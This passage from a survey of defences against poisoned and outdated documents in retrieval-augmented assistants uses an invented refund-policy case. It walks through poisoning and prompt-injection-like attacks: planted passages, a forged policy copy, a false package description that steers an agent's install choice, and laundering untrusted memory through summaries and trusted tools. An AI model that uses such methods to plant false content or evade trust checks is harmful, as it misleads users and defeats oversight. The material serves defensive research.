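If a training slide and an old help page also say 60 days, they and the superseded policy form a consistent set of three, and the filter would drop the current policy because it is outnumbered. This could happen often after a rule changes, since the new figure may be in one document while the old figure remains in every page that copied it.

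### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits how much any one bad passage can affect the answer, without trying to identify which passages are bad. In the basic version, the model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and says "I don't know" if it doesn't help. The system then combines the answers.

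For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the answers from different passages. Free-form answers are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that enough answers share. It then asks the model to answer again from those keywords alone. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so one bad passage can add at most one to any count, however often it repeats the keyword. Another version combines the model's predictions for the next word as it writes.

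This limit allows a mathematical guarantee, which Xiang and colleagues call a certificate. Suppose the system retrieves $k$ passages and an attacker can insert at most $k'$ of them. The inserted passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the top $k-k'$ good passages always remain. If $v_1$ of these vote for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result when

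$$v_1-v_2>k'.$$

For example, an attacker might control one of ten passages. Of the other nine, five support 30 days, two support 60 days and two support neither. The lead is three votes and the attacker has only one, so nothing the attacker writes can change the answer. If the nine had split four to three, the attacker could force a tie, and the answer would no longer be guaranteed.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which a test against known attacks cannot establish. When one of ten passages was bad, Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. These are minimum figures, and the system did better against the attacks they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. They used small models that are now old,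 with 100 questions from each question-answering dataset.

The guarantee depends on the limit $k'$. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful good passages must outnumber bad ones, since otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. When half of the ten passages were bad, they could certify nothing. In the original PoisonedRAG setting, five planted passages can fill all five places, which is far from meeting this assumption.

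When only one document answers a question correctly, a single forgery is enough to remove the guarantee that voting provides. In the refund case, only one page says 30 days, so the correct answer can never lead by more than one vote. Voting works best for facts that many independent sources repeat, but a company's rules often have one official source, usually by design.

Such a certificate also does not show that the leading answer is right. Suppose five of the nine passages are old pages that give 60 days and only two give 30. An attacker still could not change the outcome, but the system would reliably give the wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues can count only correct answers as certified because they have an answer key, which a company would not have for its employees' questions.

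### The case for filtering by text

Filters have an advantage over labels because they need no record of who wrote a document, who may edit it or when someone last reviewed it. A company could add a filter to its existing system this week and apply it to every file, including web pages by unknown authors. Xiang and colleagues also argue that extra information such as timestamps and search rank can be manipulated, and they choose not to rely on it. A filter might also stop a forgery that labels would let through, such as one that an intruder uses a stolen account to save in the policy folder.

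Filters can also need little computing power. RAGDefender took about 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor. When Kim and colleagues tried to evade detection by making the poisoned passages less alike, replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing the passages, the attack success rate stayed between 8% and 15%, compared with 97% without a defence in one of these tests.

These detection rates come mostly from tests on similar attacks, though. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poison containing the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's released code does. When they rewrote the poison, several filters began to miss most of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a general mismatch, in which many filters look for odd text while attackers increasingly write fluent text that fits the collection.

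Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use. *GuardRAG* (2026), a filter, does better by reporting the share of poisoned documents removed separately from the share of clean ones removed. The share of clean documents removed matters a great deal when poisoned ones are rare. Suppose one retrieved passage in a thousand is poisoned, and a filter performs as well as Cheng and colleagues' did against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Out of 100,000 passages, it would block about 96 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 2,800 clean ones.

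Cheng and colleagues argue that the passages their filter removes by mistake are mostly irrelevant or low quality, so losing them rarely changes an answer. That may be true when several passages contain the answer. But if the filter blocks the only page that gives the current refund period, the assistant has to rely on whatever is left.

### Documents that were correct when written

Stale documents are the clearest case that checks on the text miss. The outdated 60-day policy has normal perplexity and is about as relevant to the question as it should be.

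Better detection wouldn't solve this, because a filter that examines only the question and one passage must give the same result whenever it receives the same two texts. The 60-day policy was correct in February and wrong in April, but its text hadn't changed, so the filter will be wrong about it in one of those months.

Filters that compare passages have more evidence to use, because the new policy enters the store in March and contradicts the old one. But the contradiction doesn't show which policy is current. Counting the pages that give each figure favours the one people have copied more often, and the old figure has had longer to spread.

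The rejected draft is also hard to catch, because "80 days" is an ordinary phrase. A grouping filter may remove both the draft and the current policy because they are so similar. The import check found the error by comparing the file with the original scan, which a filter working on the extracted text doesn't have.

A filter could search for phrases such as "no longer valid" or "replaced by", which would help with old pages that someone had later marked. The 60-day policy has no such phrase because it predates its replacement.

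## The view that trust should follow the document's source

Some researchers would judge a document by who supplied it and how it reached the store, because its wording often gives no sign that it is wrong.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) offers direct evidence from US government figures such as tax deductions and benefit rates. When Patil changed a deduction in a passage from 15,000 to 65,000 dollars, the old and new embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 174 such changes, a filter set to flag shifts of 0.05 would have caught none, and bigger changes to the number didn't produce bigger shifts. Patil also gives a proof for embedding models that average over the words of a passage. It assumes that changing one word doesn't change the other words' vectors, which isn't true of most current models, so the measurements are more convincing than the theorem. A filter that compares embeddings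 would measure almost no difference between the current refund policy and a copy with only the figure changed.

Few researchers have worked on defending the store itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists 42 attack papers that are mainly about planting bad content in the store, but only four of its 56 defence papers are mainly about the store's integrity and provenance. These counts depend on the survey's selection and classification of papers, but the imbalance is probably real.

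### Signatures at import

The first version of RAGShield treats the document store like a software supply chain, in which a company checks who built a component before installing it. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes, and signs it with a private key. At import, RAGShield checks the hash and signature and refuses files that fail. Its trust-weighted ranking then places verified sources higher in the search results than relevance alone would. RAGShield also compares new documents with authoritative ones and looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and unusual numbers.

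Patil tested this on 200 questions from Natural Questions with a store of 500 passages. The attackers ranged from an outsider without a signature to an insider who knew the defence, held a valid key and planted fake supporting documents. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only | Content checks only | All of RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned files | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
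| Forger of signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text from human readers | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures alone gave no protection against insiders. The colleague in sales, for example, could sign a false document with a valid key, and a system that checks only signatures would admit it. A later version of the paper states this as a general result for anyone who holds a valid key.

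The content checks alone did as well as the whole system in every row, so this test gives no evidence that signatures add protection. The attacks were also weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time without any defence, compared with 88% or more in the original PoisonedRAG tests. Patil simulated the signatures and the rival defences. The simulated version of RobustRAG, the voting system, did almost as well as RAGShield.

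The content checks need a mostly sound store to compare new files with. Attacks on the full system succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the store was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was. Edits to existing files were even harder to catch. Patil had an insider replace 20 documents with copies that differed by one number, such as 1789 for 1788. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time because the checks skipped documents already in the store. Patil proposes recording every file's hash at launch and requiring a new signature after any change. That would expose an unauthorised edit to the refund policy, but not a separate file that the colleague signs.

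In the later version, RAGShield extracts each figure, works out what it refers to and compares it with the same figure in other sources. It caught all 430 false figures that Patil created from real tax documents, while embedding-based defences missed 79% to 90%. This comparison works well for tax rules because several official publications repeat the same amounts, but a company's refund period may appear on only one official page. Because a single conflicting source is enough to raise suspicion, an old page that gives the period as 60 days could cast doubt on the correct 30-day policy. Patil's system allows for changes that follow a known government schedule, but changes to company policies rarely follow one.

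Signing also takes preparation. Patil notes that most government documents have no signing system yet, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Most companies would have to start with a few important folders.

### Spreading trust from document to document

Signatures can't help with the many unsigned documents. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from user feedback on some documents and extend it to the rest. If a user reports a wrong answer, the TrustPropRAG system is meant to find the documents behind it and mark them as unreliable.

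The system builds a graph in which each document is a point. A supporting link joins documents that come from the same source or back each other's claims, and a contradicting link joins documents that conflict. Each link has a weight $w_{ij}$ for how certain the relation is. The system then chooses a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1 for every document by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{supporting}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2+\sum_{\text{contradicting}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2+\lambda_f\sum_{\text{marked}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2.$$

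The first sum pulls the scores of supporting documents together. The second pushes the scores of contradicting documents apart, so a high score for one means a low score for the other. The third ties the scores of marked documents to the users' verdicts $y_i$, which are near 1 for reliable and near 0 for unreliable. $\lambda_f$ sets how much the verdicts count. Li and Chen prove that the upper limit on a mark's effect shrinks by a constant factor with each further link.

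The feedback is essential because the graph shows only that two documents conflict, not which one is right. If nobody has marked either document, scores of 1 and 0 fit the formula just as well as 0 and 1.

At search time, the system ranks documents by

$$r_i=\alpha\tau_i+(1-\alpha)s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is relevance, scaled to match the trust score, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. It also gives the language model the trust scores and tells it to rely more on documents that score highly.

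Li and Chen took 300 questions from each of three datasets, added false documents for half of the questions and simulated feedback on 30% of all documents. With ordinary search and the rival methods, 38% to 57% of the top five documents were factual, depending on the dataset and search method, compared with 77% to 96% with TrustPropRAG. TrustPropRAG's share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than the best rival's.

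Part of this gain comes from a setup that favored the method. Two of the datasets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups and gave the false documents groups of their own. A single bad mark could then lower the score of every false document in its group. When they removed these groups, the factual share fell from 92% to 79%. Spreading the feedback still helped, since the same feedback without spreading gave only 62%.

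The refund case shows that the formula lets wrong documents raise one another's scores. Suppose all four documents contradict one another with full certainty, and someone marks only the current policy as reliable. With $\lambda_f=1$ and a target of 1, the current policy gets a score of 0.65 and each wrong document gets 0.47. The altered copy would then outrank the current policy if its scaled relevance were more than about 0.26 higher. The wrong documents score this high because the second sum penalises any contradicting pair whose scores don't add up to 1, even when both are wrong. If someone also marks the altered copy as unreliable, with a target of 0, its score falls only to 0.33. Same-source links could make the problem worse by pulling the superseded policy and the rejected draft up towards the current policy, since the policy team wrote all three.

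Misled users may also give wrong feedback. TrustPropRAG still beat the version without feedback when 40% of the marks were wrong, but those errors were random. An employee who sees "180 days" in the cited file may well approve the answer, as may every colleague who asks the same question, and their mistakes would all favour the forgery.

### Scores from a committee

A company could instead ask experts to score documents before the assistant uses them. *Blockchain-Enhanced RAG via Committee-Based Credibility Scoring* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes a system for this called TrustRAG, which is unrelated to the clustering filter of the same name.

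The system first records a hash of each document on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. Registered experts, called validators, then score the document, from 0 to 10 in the tests. Each submits the score in sealed form with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a registered validator cast a valid vote without revealing the vote or the voter. A group of computers adds the hidden scores, and the document's credibility is

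$$w=\frac{S}{n\,S_{\max}},$$

where $S$ is the total, $n$ the number of validators and $S_{\max}$ the highest possible score. The search adds a multiple of $w$ to each document's relevance. Anyone can check afterwards that the system counted the votes correctly and ranked the documents by the stated rule.

Secrecy matters because people might bribe or punish validators whose votes were public. A junior employee, for instance, might hesitate to give a manager's document a low score. Changing the figure in the refund policy also changes the hash, so the altered policy does not inherit the original's score.

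But the cryptography protects only the vote count. Liu, Che and Li state that a score reflects the committee's endorsement, not the truth, and their guarantees don't cover validators who collude or make mistakes. They measured only computational overhead, and didn't test whether the scores improve answers or stop poisoned documents. Creating a proof took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and tallying 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. Both steps happen before anyone asks a question.

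The formula may also penalize documents that few validators have reviewed. If $n$ includes validators who didn't vote, a document that gets full marks from two of ten validators scores only 0.2. In a company where experts have time to review only the main policies, many sound but unreviewed documents would rank as if the experts had rejected them.

### The right to speak on a subject

If the colleague in sales signs the altered copy with a genuine key, the signature correctly identifies a sales employee as its author, but the system has no rule that sales doesn't set the refund period. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) use the term "standing" for an identified author's entitlement to make a claim about a particular subject. A system can decide whether an author has standing without knowing whether the claim is true.

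They studied AI agents that choose software packages from public registries, where publishers write their own descriptions. In one example, an agent must choose between connreef and poolwarden, two packages that do the same job. Connreef's latest update is fourteen months newer, and it has 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher added a false sentence to its description, claiming that poolwarden is the maintained successor and that development of connreef has stopped. The agent installs poolwarden. The sentence contains no command, and the publisher posted it openly under its own name.

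The attack worked in all 72 test cases on one model. With a valid signature attached to the entry, it worked in 69, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature confirmed that the publisher wrote the description, but not that the claim was true.

Louck and colleagues propose a short rule. A speaker $s$ may make a claim about property $p$ of subject $u$ if

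$$s=u\quad\text{or}\quad s\in\text{AUTHORITY}(p).$$

Publishers may describe their own packages, but anyone else needs explicit authority to describe a particular property of a package. For example, a registry might reserve for itself the power to mark packages as abandoned, but let recognised security teams report flaws in any package.

The attack still worked in all 72 cases when the researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher. Adding a warning that nobody had checked claims about other packages reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. Only deleting the offending sentence stopped every attack on that model. This counts against designs that label each passage with its source and rely on the model to decide how much to trust it, though a person who reads the same label may respond differently.

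Deletion needs care because it can also remove honest text. The standing check flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of genuine entries. Deleting sentences only in flagged entries stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. In a separate test on thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in about half of all decisions, and about a tenth of those successes remained after deletion.

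The check uses a language model to identify what each sentence is about, which is less reliable than the rule itself. Two models flagged genuine entries at similar rates but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. The rule also lets publishers lie about their own products, since they are entitled to describe them.

These tests involved packages and shop listings, so applying standing to company documents is something of an extrapolation. Each entry in a registry has a known publisher and usually describes one product, whereas a company would first have to record who has authority over each subject, as it would for the Biba model's compartments. The assistant would then drop the 180-day claim but could still use the same colleague's notes on what a client bought. Keeping such a record seems manageable for the few subjects where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

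The rule would also delete some true statements. Louck and colleagues worry most about genuine security warnings from people who aren't authorised in the registry. In a company, a customer service employee might point out in a note that the refund policy contains a typing error. That employee has no authority over refund terms, so the assistant would discard the correction and keep the error. The rule would let the superseded policy and the rejected draft through, as would labels based on editing rights.

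### How a document can lose its origin

A rule about sources works only if the system still knows where a claim came from when it uses it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes how an attacker can hide a claim's origin in assistants that save notes from one session to the next. Louck calls this laundering and identifies three routes, which could affect the refund case as follows:

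- **Summary:** The assistant condenses the altered copy into a note about refunds. The system later treats the note as the assistant's own writing.
- **Trusted tool:** The colleague types "180 days" into a client record. The company's customer database, which the assistant trusts, returns the figure.
- **Manufactured agreement:** The colleague repeats the figure in a slide, a meeting note and a help page. A system that counts agreeing documents accepts it as confirmed.

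Louck's theorem concerns defences that assign a level of trust $D(x)$ to each stored item $x$. A defence is malleable if some laundering step $L$ can raise that level without real approval from a trusted source or the user:

$$D(L(x))>D(x).$$

The theorem has three parts. A defence is malleable, and can let an untrusted item cause a forbidden action, if it relies on the item's content or on a record of derivation that rewriting can break. Forbidden actions remain possible if the system doesn't record an item's origin when saving it. They are impossible if the system keeps this record and only independent trusted sources or the user can raise an item's trust.

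Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. The safe design held in all 3,270 states. An argument partly checked by computer and partly made by hand extends this result to larger systems.

The first part follows almost directly from the definitions, because Louck defines a forbidden action by the item's origin and then considers defences that can lose track of that origin. It also can't apply to a defence that refuses everything. It still matters in practice, because a better detector can't recover an origin that nobody recorded. Louck also tested a language model that judged whether stored items looked malicious, and varied how strict it was. To stop every laundering attack, the judge had to block every legitimate action too. When it allowed all legitimate actions, 26% of the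 attacks succeeded.

The guarantee depends on the system labeling each item correctly when it arrives. The system must base the label on the channel the item came through, such as a verified tool or the user's own prompt, and never on its text. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the labels will be wrong. In the refund case, the company would have to give the policy folder its own verified channel and keep the sales team from writing to it.

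Louck's remedy is to label data permanently by its origin. Like the label lattice, the design treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, even when a trusted tool produced it, but it also keeps the label across sessions. An untrusted value can trigger a payment or another consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action with a single-use token.

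The two sources must have separate administrators and no shared supplier of data. In a test where an attacker controlled two sources with a common supplier, counting each source separately let 67% of attacks through, while counting the pair as one source stopped them all. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% got through with either method.

Across eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence. They succeeded equally often against a system that scored content, and 47% of the time against one that tracked derivation. None succeeded against Louck's design, with 192 attempts on each route. However, Louck built the rival systems for the test, and the one representing label-based defences was bound to fail because it assumed stored notes were clean. Its failure therefore isn't evidence against a label system that keeps labels on stored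 notes.

Knowing that text came from the user may not be enough to trust it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines what happens when an assistant shortens a long conversation to save space. The user's words can then appear out of order, appear twice or go missing, even though their origin label is still correct. The researchers therefore check that the assistant has the user's complete messages in their original order before it acts.

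Louck's guarantee covers actions but not ordinary answers. In the tests, poisoned notes still biased answers under every defence, including Louck's. The design can show users where a claim came from, but it would not stop the 180-day reply.

A company could extend the rule to answers about refunds, but it would run into two difficulties. First, Louck's procedure, read literally, requires two trusted confirmations whenever any untrusted document supports a value. If a training slide repeated the correct 30 days, the official policy alone would no longer be enough. Second, the fallback is to ask the user for approval, but the employee asked because they didn't know the refund period, so the request would have to go to the policy team.

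## The view that trust depends on the document's current status

Some researchers base trust on a document's status, meaning whether it has passed its checks, is in force and has not been withdrawn. Their reason is that an honest source can issue a document that later lapses or that a reviewer rejects. Even a perfect record of who wrote each file would not stop the assistant from answering "60 days", because the policy team did write the superseded policy.

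Part of the case for this view comes from data governance, the management of an organisation's records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whoever runs a retrieval system is responsible for documents that other people wrote for other purposes. The policy team probably wrote its page for staff who would find it in the policy folder, next to the newer version, and not for a search engine that returns one passage at a time.

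The rest of this view comes from research on revocation, which means declaring that something once valid no longer is. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue that systems need to check whether a record is still current when they read it. Checking where it came from doesn't help, because the organisation itself wrote the revoked record.

### How a status gets lost

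In the refund case, the record of the failed check stayed in the import log. Most systems would have the same gap by default. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that the standard retrieval pipeline has no mechanism for version control or for recording which version of a document informed an answer. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, an embedding also holds no information about when a passage expired or what it replaced. Once the system has split a file, every passage needs its own copy of the file's status or a link to it.

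A check that fails to run can also let a document through. Suppose the checking software is down for an hour, and the import step blocks only files with a recorded failure. Every file that arrives in that hour gets in and afterwards looks the same as one that passed. Shen and colleagues found this ambiguity in all five memory stores they tested, none of which distinguished a record that someone had judged current from one that nobody had judged.

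Copies can survive even when the system handles the original correctly. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an AI agent a made-up secret code, had the system store a summary and then deleted the original message. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched runs where the agent had not received the code. The summary was a word-for-word copy, so this mainly shows that an ordinary deletion can leave copies in place. In another test, only the separate parts of the code and a public rule for combining them remained, and three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

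Recovery fell to zero when the system also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, which required a complete record of each summary's sources. *Lightfoot* (2026), a retrieval system designed for clean deletion, has to clear a deleted document's extracted facts and stored vectors, as well as search logs that cite it and topic summaries that covered it. Few teams seem to test whether deleted information remains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of memory systems and warns that a system can complete its tasks while a deleted fact still affects its answers.

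### The gap between checking and using

Security researchers call a related problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, then acts on it after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, cite a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger for the definition and apply it to AI agents, where the condition can change between two tool calls. They examined 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark by hand and found this possible problem in 56. Merging pairs of calls into single operations shortened the average gap between check and use in the chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

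A document assistant may check a file's status at import and use the file months later. The 60-day policy passed its import check, and that result was correct at the time. Because importing a file and answering a question have to be separate steps, the system has to check the status again for every question.

Updates take time to reach the search index too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all of a document's old passages before inserting the new ones, so that no outdated fragments remain. It also warns that a distributed database may not make new passages searchable immediately. The assistant might therefore briefly find neither version of the refund policy and answer from the altered copy.

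The gap can also open after the system has written an answer. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a study of software that approves answers before releasing them, points out that a correction or withdrawal can invalidate an approval even when the question and answer stay the same. In the system it describes, the rule for restoring a saved answer checks whether the evidence has changed, but the rule for publishing an answer doesn't. If a company stores "60 days" as its approved reply to a common question, it needs to check the evidence every time it reuses that reply.

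If a document's status changes during a conversation, telling the model may not be enough. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten open models choose a candidate by priority, or by highest score if nobody had priority, and then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when the chosen candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. Many models seem to have dropped the conclusion along with the withdrawn reason. Letting them reason briefly first raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Removing the document and answering the question again from the start is probably safer.

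### Revoked policies in agent memory

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether systems act on a recorded status. They studied agent memory, the stores of notes that assistants keep between sessions. Many of these stores use soft revocation, which marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it for audits and questions about the past. The researchers tested whether the mark stops the search from returning the fact.

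They tested five systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). Each of their nine scenarios paired a revoked instruction, usually a policy, with a current policy that forbade what the old one allowed. In one, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent received the search results for an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine language models. In five scenarios, the agent's own instructions also forbade the unsafe action.

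In the main test, the researchers stored the old policy with its revocation already recorded. Langmem and cognee deleted it, and mem0 kept it but left it out of search results by default. The researchers couldn't test Zep because its interface has no way to add a fact that is already revoked. Graphiti returned the revoked policy, and so did mem0 after the researchers changed one setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. The researchers suggest this is because old policies tend to use more absolute wording. The model saw only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was current.

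The table combines the results for Graphiti and the altered mem0.

| Defence | Where it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 43.1% |
| Stricter prompt, telling the model to disregard superseded facts | After the search | 37.2% |
| Output filter, blocking actions that conflict with current policy | After the model's decision | 18.1% |
| Store filter, excluding records marked as revoked | Before the model reads anything | 0 of 1,620 |

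The stricter prompt made little difference because it didn't specify which fact was superseded. The output filter did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real system would not have.

The store filter's perfect score is not very surprising, because the researchers had marked exactly the right records and the filter left each model with only the current policy. The result shows that these models follow a current policy when they are given no competing one, and that a filter works when the marks are correct.

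Choosing a more capable model would not have solved the problem. The nine models took unsafe actions at rates ranging from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the lowest and highest rates both came from the group of smaller, cheaper models.

Shen and colleagues ran mem0 twice on identical data, changing only whether search could return expired records. Each run covered 81 combinations of nine scenarios and nine models. No model took an unsafe action when search hid expired records, which is mem0's default, but unsafe actions appeared in 39 of the 81 combinations when search returned them. Keeping old records therefore did no harm here as long as search excluded them, but changing one setting removed that protection.

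Correct marks were much rarer when the researchers fed in plain text saying that one policy had replaced another. Langmem, cognee and mem0 recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. Zep doesn't show its marks to the application, so developers using it can't build the filter.

The filter can also fail after an agent saves its own conclusions. When an agent had acted on a revoked policy, the researchers stored its decision as a new record in Graphiti. Later agents then acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on. When Graphiti instead processed the decisions in its usual way, it discarded most of them, and the rate was 8% to 13%. Bob's memo in the Copilot example poses the same risk, because a new memo has no revocation mark even if its figures come from a withdrawn report.

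### From agent memory to document search

Document assistants share the features that caused these failures. They commonly rank text by similarity and may put it in the prompt without its status. The store filter should therefore work for them too, provided it applies every time the assistant reads from the index.

The 43.1% figure doesn't carry over to document assistants. Each memory store held only a handful of facts and a search could return ten, so an unfiltered search was almost certain to return the revoked policy. In a large archive, the revoked policy might rank too low to appear. The agents also chose from a short list of actions, whereas a document assistant writes an answer. A memory record usually holds one fact, but one clause of a long document can lapse while the rest stays in force.

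Search can also miss the replacement for an outdated document in a large archive. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a widely used piece of software, is still unpatched. In a collection of 2,300 documents, search ranked the note announcing the fix 420th because the note used the vocabulary of a software release. The report of the flaw ranked high, so the system answered that the flaw was still unpatched. Filtering out the old report would prevent that error, but the assistant would still need a link to the note to answer correctly.

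The closest evidence to the case of company documents comes from a commercial assistant for Chinese public-service staff. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, DeepKnown, which searches about 73,000 official documents. When it imports a file, it records the issuer, effective date, region and any document the file replaces. It normally excludes documents that are out of force or don't apply before it ranks the rest. On 200 questions it scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for Google's hosted file search, which the researchers ran without version rules.

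The 9.6-point gap doesn't show how much the status fields contributed. The two systems used different models and indexes, and the company behind DeepKnown ran the test. Eight of Google's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for about 4 of the points. The paper describes three wrong answers in detail and attributes none of them to a superseded document.

### Retracted papers

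Science provides more evidence on rejected documents, because journals announce retractions publicly. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that the Retraction Watch database lists well over 50,000 retractions. Unlike the scanned refund draft, a retracted paper passed its first review and failed later.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. The three tools built for research did not do so for any. Depending on the tool, 13% to 53% of the papers appeared in overviews and article lists without a warning. The researchers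 suspect that several research tools rely on databases that don't regularly update their retraction data. These figures are for free versions that are now more than a year old, and a tool could avoid an error by not finding the paper.

*MIT Technology Review*, excerpted by beSpacific, found similar problems when it asked questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit drew on 5 of them, Perplexity on 11, Ai2 ScholarQA on 17 and Consensus on 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus said its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently.

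A tool that rarely bases answers on retracted papers doesn't necessarily recognise the retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of 93 questions about stem-cell research, ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question came from, so DeepSeek may have missed the papers.

When a document's current status is missing, models can't reliably supply it from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models failed to identify 82% to 88% of them as retracted, even though the retractions were at least nine months older than their training data.

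An assistant can also omit a retraction warning that is in its database. In the blog post *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian aarontay reports that the assistants from Scite and Primo summarised papers without a warning, although their own records flagged the papers as retracted. Another tool, Undermind, gave a warning only when the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED". Some chatbots summarised an uploaded PDF without mentioning that "RETRACTED" was stamped across the page. The post recommends excluding retracted papers by default. It suggests that if a user needs one, ordinary software, not the language model, should add the warning to the citation.

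There is little direct evidence on rejected company files. None of these studies put a file that had failed an import check into a company archive and counted the answers that relied on it. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026), a study of vector databases, distinguishes three ways to handle an unwanted document, none of which the company used in the refund case. Quarantine keeps the document out of the searchable collection without destroying it, revocation removes it after admission, and filtering at search time hides it from results but leaves it in the collection.

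### A status record for the refund documents

A basic status record needs six fields. The values below are invented.

| Field | Current policy (30 days) | Superseded policy (60 days) | Altered copy (180 days) | Rejected draft (80 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | 1 | Blank | 2 |
| Valid from | 1 March 2026 | 1 June 2023 | Blank | 1 March 2026 |
| Valid until | No end date | 1 March 2026 | Blank | No end date |
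| Replaced by | Nothing | Version 2 | Blank | Nothing |
| Check result | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Withdrawn | No | No | No | No |

Let $t$ be the date that the question is about, in this case the date of purchase. The system may use a document $d$ only if it passed its check, nobody has withdrawn it and

$$\text{valid from}(d)\le t<\text{valid until}(d).$$

For a jacket bought in April 2026, the rule allows the current policy and excludes the superseded policy and the rejected draft. For one bought in February 2026, it allows the superseded policy instead of the current one. Withdrawal needs its own field because a withdrawn document shouldn't support an answer for any date, while a lapsed policy still applies to earlier dates.

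The employee's question didn't include a purchase date. DeepKnown reports what information is missing when the evidence can't settle the answer. The refund assistant could ask when the customer bought the item, or give both periods with their dates.

Checking a document's status doesn't reliably exclude the altered copy. The copy fails the rule if its dates are blank, but if the colleague in sales can fill in those fields, it could have the same dates as the current policy and pass. The company therefore has to control who may set a document's status, which again raises the question of who has authority over refund terms.

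The DeepKnown researchers rejected the option of writing a line such as "replaced in March 2026" at the top of each old passage, for three reasons. The model might overlook the line if another passage matched the question better. The system would have to compute new embeddings for the old versions whenever a replacement arrived. A sentence is also a poor way to record that only part of a document has lapsed. With separate fields, a replacement changes one link and the text stays the same.

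### Who keeps the record, and what to do without one

Different parts of the record come from different sources. The import software can record the check result, and it should write "not checked" if the check didn't run. Only the policy team knows when its rules take effect. The simplest arrangement would be for the team to name the old version when it publishes a new one, so that the same step starts the new policy and ends the old one. For retracted papers, the company could regularly import the Retraction Watch data.

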